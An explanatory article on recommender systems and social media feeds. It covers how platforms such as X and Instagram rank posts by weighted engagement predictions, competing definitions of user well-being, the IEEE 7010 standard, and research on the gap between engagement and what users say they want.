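# User well-being as a design target for social media feeds and recommender systems

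## How a feed is ranked and what engagement means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user. Its most common output is a feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or X. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means any recorded action by a user on an item, such as a click, like, comment or share, or time spent watching. Critics, including some people who build these systems, argue that a feed should serve its users' well-being (roughly, how they feel and how well their lives go) and that engagement is a poor stand-in for it. To make well-being a design target, a platform would have to change what the software computes.

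*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommendation from search and content moderation. A search engine responds to an explicit query and personalises its results much less than a recommender does. Content moderation removes material that breaks a platform's rules. A recommender chooses from what remains, usually without a specific request from the user. Recommenders are also distinct from social media as a whole, since much of social media's effect on people depends on other design decisions, such as how an app displays posts and what buttons it offers, and on what other people choose to write.

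### From candidate posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best documented case, because the company has published large parts of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked backwards through the 2025 version, from the timeline that users see to the components that produce it. In simplified form the steps are these:

1. The system gathers candidates. For X's "For You" timeline it collects some 1,700 posts, from accounts the viewer follows and from accounts the viewer does not. To find posts by unfamiliar accounts, it draws on about 35 sources, many of which rely on models of the viewer's interests and past interactions.
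2. A machine-learning model predicts what the viewer would do with each candidate. X's default model in that release produces 15 probabilities per post, one for each kind of action (like, reply, repost and so on).
3. A formula called the value model combines those predictions into one score.
4. Filters remove posts. Some run before scoring and drop anything older than 48 hours, any duplicate and anything the viewer has already seen. Others run afterwards and, if X switches them on, drop posts that the company's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.
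5. The system assembles the page, mixing the highest-scoring posts with advertisements, account suggestions and other modules.

The number of candidate posts varies by year and company. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version of X's pipeline, which started with roughly 1,500 candidates and used a simple model to narrow them down before a large neural network scored the rest. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Instagram's owner, Meta, reports that Instagram's last ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates each time a user requests the feed. Both companies' ranking systems centre on a value model.

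### The value model

In its basic form the value model is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that action. (Some terms are amounts rather than probabilities, such as expected seconds of viewing.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a platform counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and comments, with a weight of 10. Post A is a quarrel, and the model predicts a 0.05 probability that a particular viewer will like it and a 0.06 probability that they will comment. Post B is a useful guide, with a 0.20 probability of a like and a 0.02 probability of a comment.

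| | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, the quarrel | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 10 × 0.06 = 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Post B, the guide | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 | 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 | 0.40 |

The quarrel ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the guide, because someone at this imaginary platform decided that a comment is worth ten likes. Nobody there had to decide to promote quarrels for this to happen. The guide would rank first if a comment were worth less than 3.75 likes.

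Li and Gao distinguish a ranking system's predictions of how users will react from the weights it gives those reactions. The predictions can be checked against what users then do. The weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth, and click data cannot show that they are correct. They can be assessed only by whether they serve some further goal, such as users' well-being.

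In the weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reports that the 2023 formula also put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet". It adds that platforms change their weights often. Outsiders cannot always see these weights. In X's 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights default to zero, and Bekavac and Mayer did not find the values X actually used anywhere in it. X published another version in January 2026, with a prediction model built on Grok's architecture, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. According to Li and Gao, that version kept the weighted sum.

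In a weighted sum, every action can substitute for every other at a fixed rate, so a post that will provoke no thoughtful replies can still reach the top if enough people are likely to tap the heart. A large change in one weight doesn't necessarily reorder the feed much. When Li and Gao put the 2026 weights into their own reconstruction of the 2023 system, the new ordering of posts correlated with the old one at 0.995, where 1 means an identical order, presumably because posts that attract one kind of reaction tend to attract the others. Their simulation was fitted to posts about the 2024 US election, so the exact figure may not carry over to the live service.

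Production formulas are more complicated than the sum above. After adding up the terms, X's code multiplies the score by further factors. With the default settings, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 of its score, a reply also keeps 0.75, and a post that is both keeps 0.5625. If the quarrel in the example were such a reply, its score would fall from 0.65 to about 0.37 and the guide would rank higher. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) that a full ranking algorithm often contains hundreds of additional terms and context-dependent adjustments.

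A high predicted probability of a like may reflect the post or a viewer who likes nearly everything. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted probability of a like and the viewer's past rate of liking, so much of what the formula rewards as a reaction to the post is habit. They keep the original prediction and add a second, separately weighted term for how far it exceeds the viewer's baseline. Engineers can try such a term easily because the value model is a formula, and adding a term is a configuration change that ships within hours.

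### Six kinds of signal

Engagement is one of several things a platform can measure. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues sorts signals into six kinds. It came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Many of its claims rest on what practitioners said they had seen inside their companies, and it cites public evidence where that exists.

| Signal | What it records | Examples |
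|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to come back | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that does not depend on who views it | Toxicity, informativeness, spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one specific post or video | "Is this post worth your time?" |
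| User-level survey | A user's answer about overall experience, mood or life | Satisfaction with the app, life satisfaction |
| User control | A setting or button that changes what the user will see later | Follow, mute, block, "see less like this" |

Engagement and retention are separate measurements, since a person can comment many times one day and delete the app the next. People often treat them as the same thing, and companies have some reason to, because the workshop found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings users back more than a chronological feed does.

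The signals also differ in who supplies them. Engagement comes from everyone who uses the service, though a small fraction of users often accounts for most of it. At most a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. Surveys reach a small random sample, so platforms that want to rank by the answers have to train a model to predict everyone else's.

### Four levels of objective

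"The platform optimises for engagement" is a common sentence with at least four meanings. Cunningham and colleagues separate them by where in the company the metric does its work:

1. As a company goal, the metric is one that executives track for the whole business or a large team, typically daily active users or revenue.
2. As a holdout goal, it is the yardstick for a team's work over six to twelve months. The team compares users who received its changes with a group who did not.
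3. In a launch test, it informs the decision to release one particular change, after an experiment of a week or two.
4. In the ranking formula, it is one of the terms in the value model, such as the predicted probability of a click.

A company can maximise different quantities at different levels. It might include predicted comments in its ranking formula because people who comment tend to return, release only changes that raise the number of sessions, and report revenue to its shareholders. Whether it "optimises for comments" depends on which level the speaker means.

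The levels matter even more for well-being, because they require different kinds of data. A term in the ranking formula needs a value for every pairing of viewer and post, thousands of times a second. Life satisfaction describes a person rather than a pairing, and researchers measure it by asking that person now and then. Retention has no value for a single pairing either, so no platform can simply insert "daily active users" into the formula. Engineers instead use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one they care about, and then check at the higher levels whether using it improved the outcome they wanted. Even for retention, participants at the workshop called finding the best weights a hard statistical problem without a consensus solution. Instagram's engineers tune their weights with an automated search that tries settings on live users and uses the results to choose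 what to try next.

### How platforms test a change

Companies usually test a new ranking system with a randomised experiment. They assign users by chance to the old system or the new one, so that any difference between the groups comes from the system or from luck. In the tests that Chen and colleagues report, each version of the formula ran on 3 percent of traffic, and the engineers compared results over seven days. They relied mostly on sessions as the closest available proxy for daily active users, reasoning that sessions are hard to inflate by reordering posts because each one requires the user to come back.

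Typical gains are tiny. One new term raised sessions by 0.066 percent, which was enough at Instagram's scale to justify releasing it. Teams also accept losses on one metric, including time spent, for gains on another. Instagram released a term based on predicted taps of a "See more" button because it raised a measure of users' interest in recommended posts by 0.63 percent, even though it reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118 percent.

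Short tests can be misleading. The term that had raised sessions by 0.066 percent showed no measurable effect on them about eight weeks later, after engineers had retuned the formula around it. Platforms measure the lasting effect of many changes together by keeping a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old system for months or years. Facebook once kept a group whose feeds used fewer of its quality scores, such as its penalty for clickbait. After one month these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, which made the quality scores look bad for business. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

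Companies report changes in sessions or clicks as percentages. Survey answers use different scales, so researchers report changes in them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread between people. If answers to a life-satisfaction question on a scale from 0 to 10 had an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 SD would be a tenth of a point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. Under the usual statistical conventions, an experiment needs about 6,300 respondents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01 SD. Only the largest platforms can routinely collect that many answers. A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a minority. For example, a 1 percent change across all users may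 be a 10 percent change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest.

### From clicks to well-being

Early recommenders relied on users' ratings rather than engagement. *Beyond Engagement*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI on a workshop it held in 2020, traces recommenders to the mid-1990s, when GroupLens asked readers of the Usenet discussion boards to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted what each reader would rate highly. Netflix used star ratings in the same way. But most people would not rate every item, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

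Ranking by clicks encouraged clickbait, headlines that people open and then regret opening. Partnership on AI describes clickbait as a mismatch between what users click and what they value. In 2012, YouTube tried to address the weakness of clicks by also ranking on watch time. Clicks fell at first, but the company says more people came back in the long run. Watch time has the same flaw in a milder form, since people also spend time on videos they would rather have skipped. Critics blamed engagement ranking for compulsive use, conspiracy theories and political polarisation, though how far it causes any of these is disputed.

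There is a serious case for optimising for engagement, because a service needs people to use it whether it is funded by advertising, subscriptions or public money. Partnership on AI notes that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest broadcasters such as the BBC. Critics therefore had to propose a better target, and Stray and colleagues ask what a recommender should optimise for instead. Telling engineers to avoid harm does not answer that question, because a ranking formula still has to place some items first.

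Well-being was an obvious candidate for a design target, partly because economists and statisticians had spent decades looking for measures of progress broader than gross domestic product, and governments had begun to use well-being surveys in making policy. Facebook described its 2018 turn to "meaningful social interactions" partly in terms of well-being. The engineering body IEEE gathered hundreds of existing well-being metrics into a standard for AI systems, IEEE 7010, which recommends measuring well-being before and after a product change and comparing the difference with that in a control group of non-users. These metrics reflect a consensus built up over decades about which parts of life are worth measuring, but Partnership on AI cautioned that governments developed them to judge policies for whole populations, and that many are too general to guide what a recommender selects.

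## What well-being could mean as a target

Government well-being surveys cover very different things, including how people feel, how they judge their lives, their health and income, and air quality. A feed that improves one of these may worsen another, so a company that wanted to rank for well-being would have to choose among at least six definitions, each with serious defenders.

### Six definitions

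The simplest definition of well-being is momentary feeling. On a hedonic account, people do well when they feel good and are free of pain. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, connect this idea to the utilitarian philosophy of Jeremy Bentham and note its long influence on research into how people use computers. On one common scale, listed in an IEEE overview of such instruments, people report on twelve feelings, including joy, fear and anger. A recommender built on this definition would predict each viewer's mood after each post and rank the posts accordingly. It would rank unpleasant but important posts, such as flood warnings, too low.

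Life satisfaction, a person's judgement of their life as a whole, is steadier than their mood. Researchers usually ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and people often answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, recommended life satisfaction as the primary measure in its original guidelines on subjective well-being. By 2023, 20 of 27 national well-being initiatives in its member states included some measure of subjective well-being. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reports that passing moods have little effect on the answers. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reports that the answers also correlate with how people make major life decisions. A recommender with this target would favour whatever leaves people more satisfied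 with their lives months later, perhaps a post that gets someone to join a choir. But people may judge their lives partly by comparison with others. If so, a feed showing them only people who are worse off could raise their scores without improving their lives.

Researchers disagree on how to classify life satisfaction. Docherty and Biega group it with moods as hedonic well-being, while the OECD treats life evaluation, feelings and eudaimonia as three separate components.

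Eudaimonia is the ancient Greek term for living well. On this account, well-being consists of developing one's capacities, pursuing a purpose and acting on one's own values. Its defenders include philosophers in Aristotle's tradition and many psychologists, but they have not agreed on a single version. Docherty and Biega cite a count of 45 versions and 63 measures in the research literature. A eudaimonic recommender would rank a language lesson above a prank video. Joers and De Luca (2026) took a first step towards one in *Tell Me What You Like and I Tell You What You Aim*. With the help of 229 participants, they labelled 2,946 films, songs and books on a scale that separates pleasure, comfort and relaxation from meaning, excellence and growth. This approach would poorly serve a nurse who has just finished a meaningful night shift and wants to laugh. Giving each film a fixed label also ignores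 differences between viewers, since the same film may change one person's life and be background noise to another.

Some economists and philosophers think people do well when they get what they want, or what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Such considered preferences differ from both clicks and quick survey answers. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, argue that informed and deliberate judgements, perhaps made in retrospect, are better guides than immediate ones, and note that many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matched their goals. This account has difficulty with people whose considered preferences are not about their own good. A volunteer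 moderator who decides, after careful thought, to keep reading abusive posts so that others don't have to may sleep badly and be worse off despite getting what they want.

Clinicians often work with a narrower concept, the absence of symptoms of depression and anxiety, which they can assess with short questionnaires such as the PHQ-8. Docherty and Biega think that clinical categories provide a firmer basis than well-being, though they still involve value judgements. They also see harm reduction as an alternative to the intimate data collection that a fuller model of well-being would require. A recommender with this target would hold back material that makes symptoms worse, but it would have little to offer a user who has no symptoms but is bored and aimless. The target is also narrower than the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes well-being and "not merely the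 absence of disease or infirmity". Platforms could also detect few of the symptoms. Docherty and Biega expected only two of the eight criteria in a test for internet addiction to show clearly in engagement data. The others concern things like lying to one's family or feeling restless when offline.

The sixth definition, community well-being, applies to groups. It covers how well a community functions and is governed, with indicators such as voter turnout and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Stray is the main advocate of using it for recommender systems. He imagines a news recommender whose operators judge it by polarisation and tolerance among its readers, and not only by each reader's satisfaction. He also points out that this target can mislead, because measured polarisation may fall when a minority stops speaking.

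### Three items, six verdicts

Suppose a platform has to rank a funny clip, a grim but important news report, and a weight-loss video that would go to someone with an eating disorder. The table gives a plausible reading of how each definition would apply to them. Evidence about a particular item's effects could change some entries.

| Definition | Funny clip | Grim news report | Weight-loss video |
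|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary feeling | High | Low | Depends on how the viewer feels straight afterwards |
| Life satisfaction | Little effect | Little effect | Low, if such videos make the viewer more dissatisfied over time |
| Meaning and growth | Low | High | Low, though it may look like self-improvement |
| Considered preferences | High, up to the amount the viewer endorses | High for those who want to be informed | Depends on whether the illness has shaped the preference |
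| Absence of symptoms | Neutral | Low for anxious viewers | Low |
| Community well-being | Neutral | High | Low, if wide circulation spreads harmful dieting |

A single funny clip is easy to judge. Stray and colleagues count entertainment as a contribution to well-being, especially as a short-term emotional experience. The fiftieth clip of the evening is harder. It may still be funny, so a feed designed to improve mood would keep serving clips like it, even though the viewer would, on reflection, have stopped at ten.

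The definitions of well-being differ most over the news report, and better measurement would not remove the difference. Even if we knew that the report lowers readers' mood and makes them better citizens, a feed designed to improve mood would still rank it lower than one designed to strengthen community.

The definitions mostly agree on the outcome for the weight-loss video, but to reach it the platform has to know something about the viewer and then act against their request. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer a user's eating disorder may, or even must, override the user's expressed wish to see dieting videos if research indicates that these videos harm people with such disorders. They also note that respect for privacy suggests a platform should not try to infer a disease at all, even where early help would be useful. A user who searches for these videos at midnight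 may want them gone the next morning, but the illness can shape that later judgement too. A platform that relied on considered preferences would therefore need a rule for which judgements are sound, and it could not get that rule from the user's preferences alone.

### What IEEE 7010 asks designers to assess

The working group behind IEEE 7010, the engineering standard on well-being, included nearly all of these definitions. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the group, report in their paper *IEEE 7010* that the standard defines well-being as the lasting physical, mental and social flourishing of individuals, communities and populations, in a thriving natural environment and with their economic needs met. Its indicators fall into twelve domains: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being,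 satisfaction with life, and work.

Designers carry out an assessment in five activities:

1. They work out what the system does, what need it meets, who uses it (including people they did not intend it for), who else it may affect and how. They then put these questions to users and other affected people in interviews or focus groups.
2. They choose indicators and assemble them into a dashboard, recording where each one comes from, why they chose it, which domain it belongs to and any changes they made to it.
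3. They plan and carry out data collection, starting with a baseline.
4. They analyse the results and use them to improve the system.
5. They repeat the process and revise the indicators as they learn.

IEEE classes the document as a recommended practice, which is stronger than a guide and weaker than a full standard. Compliance is voluntary, unlike the legal duties that some governments place on large platforms. IEEE (2020) lists the document as active, but Schiff and colleagues knew of no examples of its use when it came out.

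For a feed, the first activity is probably the most useful, because it makes a team identify the people affected who are not its customers. The dashboard is less useful, because a ranking formula needs relative weights for outcomes such as a slightly better mood and a slightly better-informed vote, and none of the five activities provides them.

### Stray's case for community indicators

Stray mainly argues that a community's well-being is not the sum of its members' satisfaction. People's choices affect others, their preferences conflict, and some goods exist only if many people act together, so a system that serves each person separately can leave all of them worse off. Averages can also hide harm to one city or age group, and an effect can reverse when analysts divide the population differently.

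He thinks controls that let people choose for themselves are essential but not enough on their own. A control panel can only have so many settings, and few people change them, so the defaults have to promote well-being anyway. Even if everyone chose their settings perfectly, the collective problem would remain.

Stray takes the OECD's Better Life Index as a model for the indicators. The index covers eleven domains and combines statistics such as air pollution and long-term unemployment with people's own reports. Because such measures are mostly too general for a news feed, he expects designers to need new ones for outcomes such as polarisation and tolerance. He wants these to measure the outcomes directly. Counting the opposing views in a feed would not be an adequate substitute, because exposure to such views can increase polarisation.

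There is some evidence that platforms can change an indicator of this kind. Stray and colleagues describe a large experiment in which social media messages raised voter turnout by about 1 percent. Those messages were about voting, though, and the effect of ranking weights on a community's tolerance is less direct and much harder to trace.

### A contested concept

Docherty and Biega have a more basic objection to the whole enterprise. They argue that any claim about what makes a life go well is a judgement about how people ought to live, and that people have often presented such judgements as facts about human nature. One of their examples is the argument, common in early twentieth-century Britain, that women were naturally inferior in intellect and therefore unfit to vote. A company that picks a well-being metric makes the same general kind of judgement on behalf of everyone whose feed it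 ranks, and can do so without telling them. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) similarly warns that metrics can create an illusion of objectivity and so take political decisions out of the reach of democratic processes.

Docherty and Biega, for example, cite critics who think the seemingly neutral life-satisfaction question reflects a particular Western view of the self, in which well-being is each individual's own affair. Researchers working from traditions that emphasise duty and social harmony would ask a different question. Platforms that start in rich countries may carry the Western view with them as they expand.

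Docherty and Biega also favour what they call structural accounts, on which well-being depends heavily on income, housing, discrimination and access to health care. They argue that a platform that measures only what users do on the app will overlook these causes and treat better self-control as the remedy. Community workers have a similar complaint about public policy. *Reclaiming the well-being agenda in community development* (Asenjo Palma, 2025) describes how many of them turned against the term "well-being" because governments had used it to support neoliberal agendas.

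The charge of paternalism would apply even to a company with the correct definition of well-being. People are entitled to make their own choices, including poor ones, and social media companies have no mandate to improve them. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* goes further, arguing that flourishing cannot be optimised from outside at all. If someone else made all the right choices for you, your life might be pleasant, but it would not be your own. This objection is strongest against the eudaimonic target, because self-direction is part of what that target is supposed to promote, and weakest against considered preferences, where the user remains the judge.

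One reply is that optimising for engagement also involves a value judgement. Whoever decides that a comment is worth ten likes has taken a view about what is good for people, or has decided that it doesn't matter. Docherty and Biega agree that designs which look only at engagement also perpetuate a particular account of well-being. Partnership on AI argues that large-scale optimisation is already happening, and that there is little reason to think ignoring its effects would improve them. These arguments seem right. They undermine the claim that engagement is a neutral default, but they don't justify any particular replacement. They also leave open whether such systems should be built at all, and Docherty and Biega want designers to treat not building them as a legitimate option.

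The more constructive reply is to set a more modest target. A platform can stop recommending videos that people say they regret watching without having a theory of the good life. Schiff and colleagues advise anyone who works on a single dimension of well-being to say so and to show where it fits among the twelve domains, which at least makes the judgement explicit. Partnership on AI adds that people building current systems can observe the results and change the metric.

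Communities can also help define their own target. *Challenging Social Media Threats using Collective Well-Being-aware Recommendation Algorithms* (Ognibene, Wilkens and colleagues, 2021) proposes a recommender for communities of teenage students. It would optimise a measure of collective well-being that the community helps to define, with guidance from educators. The framework has preliminary results for some of its components, which don't yet show that students would be better off. Stray and colleagues (2021) describe a more developed example, in which researchers worked with a food charity. Donors, drivers and recipient organisations each built a model of the trade-offs they preferred, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. Stray and colleagues report that the system distributed food better and that people saw it as fairer.

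A food charity has one task and a few kinds of stakeholder, but a platform may have a billion users, and Partnership on AI concedes that it is not obvious how to ask them what to optimise for, or even how to phrase the question. Docherty and Biega worry that participation could make users responsible for safeguarding, a job they never asked for. Narrow, local targets avoid much of the dispute, but mainly where the people affected can be found and consulted, which is not the case for the largest feeds.

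### Choices within any definition

A designer who has defined well-being still has to decide, among other things, whose well-being counts. Users are the natural answer, but a feed also affects the people who make the posts and people who have never opened the app. Stray asks designers to make this choice explicit before they intervene.

Designers must also choose the period over which to measure well-being. Entertainment may satisfy someone tonight while more informative content benefits them over a year, and a target measured over a short period will favour the entertainment. Short periods are tempting because the data arrive sooner. Stray and colleagues list optimisation over months or years as an open problem.

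Well-being targets also differ in how much of a user's life they cover. A measure of how people feel while using the app will respond to changes in the feed, but it won't show that a user who enjoys every session has stopped seeing friends. A measure of life as a whole would include friendships, but also the user's job, health and marriage, over which the feed has little influence.

Finally, the designer has to decide how to weigh some users' gains against other users' losses. In an invented example, 1,000 users rate their lives from 0 to 10, and a ranking change raises 990 of the ratings by 0.1 points and lowers the other 10 by 5 points. The gains total 99 points and the losses 50, so the average rises by 0.049 and a team that maximises the average will release the change. A team that puts the worst-off first will reject it if those ten users end up at the bottom of the scale. A team could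 also take a position in between, such as giving extra weight to losses among people who are doing badly. Counting the losses double in this example would bring them to 100 points, and the team would reject the change.

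## Why engagement and well-being come apart

The case for optimising engagement rests largely on the idea that users' behaviour shows what is good for them. If it did, a company would not have to choose a definition of well-being. People have other things to do with their time, so if they open an app every morning and stay longer when it orders posts in a certain way, the obvious explanation is that they value what they find there. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences. They have often trusted these more than stated preferences, because survey answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear.

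The evidence on usage also favours engagement ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one. Engagement ranking also raises retention, according to evidence from Cunningham and colleagues' workshop. That evidence is harder to dismiss, because people decide again each time they return.

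Optimizing a feed for engagement relies on inferring what people want from what they do, and that inference can be wrong. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the guest's behavior would have looked the same to the host.

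Critics of engagement ranking often don't distinguish between the claims that it shows people things they dislike, that it makes them use the service more than they want to, and that it lowers their well-being. Each can be true without the others. Someone may enjoy every video and still regret spending an hour watching. Someone else may see so many irritating posts that they close the app early, and a third person may stay ten minutes too long each day with no effect on their well-being.

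### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan ask whether a platform that sincerely tries to please its users can still fail them. The platform in their model wants its users to be happy and has no interest in advertising revenue, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user consists of two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" is reflective and looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. The user views items one after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

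- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- q, the "span" of the content, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, its "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes on to the next item automatically.

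A session has two phases. At first system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The unwanted phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each item costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the phases together gives the expected net benefit of a session, E[S], and its expected length, E[T]:

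E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If E[S] would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

The table applies these formulas to invented feeds, with W set to 1. In the feed with p = 0.75, for example, the wanted phase adds 0.5/0.1 = 5 units of benefit and the unwanted phase subtracts 0.75/0.25 = 3, for a net benefit of 2.

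| Feed | v̄ | q | p | Items per session, E[T] | Net benefit, E[S] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

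Suppose engineers make a feed more moreish in steps and test each version. Every test looks like a success because sessions grow from 10 items to 11, 13 and 15, but the user's net benefit falls from 5 to zero. If the engineers go one step further, the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

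The feed that stays interesting for longer also produces sessions of 15 items, but its users gain 7.5. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which of these feeds it has built. An outsider who writes a browser plug-in to rerank the feed has the same problem if the plug-in has access only to data on behaviour.

A padded feed can serve users badly even if they never act on impulse. Like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, it keeps people watching because they haven't yet got what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the feed with the most engagement is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish than the best one or have both a longer span and less value per item.

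Moreishness isn't always bad, since people may also be glad to have seen the content that grabs them. Suppose v̄ rises with p, with v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p, while q stays at 0.9. The net benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero at a p of about 0.90, where sessions are longest, at nearly 19 items. In this case, users would be slightly worse off on a platform that eliminated all unwanted viewing than on one that left them viewing one item too many.

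Engagement can also be a good guide to well-being, provided that no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds a, and v̄ always stays within b of some value v₀, then the user's loss from maximising engagement is at most 2b × E[T] + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a), where E[T] is the expected session length under the feed that is best for the user. With a = 0.05, b = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and sessions of 10 items, the loss is less than 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use small surveys, and track how many people come as well as how long they stay, to find out whether their feeds meet these conditions.

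The model supports a narrower conclusion than many critics draw. Its users know what a visit is worth to them on average and stay away if it isn't worthwhile. An engagement-maximising platform can therefore take away all the benefit of using it, but it cannot leave people worse off on average than if it did not exist. Showing that it can would require a further assumption, such as that users misjudge how long they will stay. The model also leaves out habits, and it assumes that the reflective self is always right, which is open to the same objections as any account of well-being based on considered preferences.

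### Posts that people say they don't want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, reporting how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

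The chronological tweets provide a baseline for people's own choices. Someone who follows angry accounts will have an angry chronological feed too, so a difference between the feeds reflects what the ranking added. The main differences, in standard deviations, were these:

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, in political tweets | +0.24 SD |
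| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

These results support the claim that engagement ranking shows people things they dislike, but only for political tweets, which cause most of the public argument. Across all tweets in the sample, participants slightly preferred what the engagement-based algorithm had chosen.

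Milli and colleagues then simulated a different ranking by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. Its political tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new selection dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people more political content they already agree with. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

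It is too early to treat this as a general property of stated preferences. The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected by engagement ranking, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without the increase in agreeable content. People may also answer differently when judging a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults weighed the diversity and balance of perspectives across a feed instead of judging each post in isolation.

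The audit has other limits. It captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. It measured participants' feelings about political opponents in reaction to individual tweets, and those reactions may fade. Milli and colleagues point out that an experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

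*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, from a standard psychological theory. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

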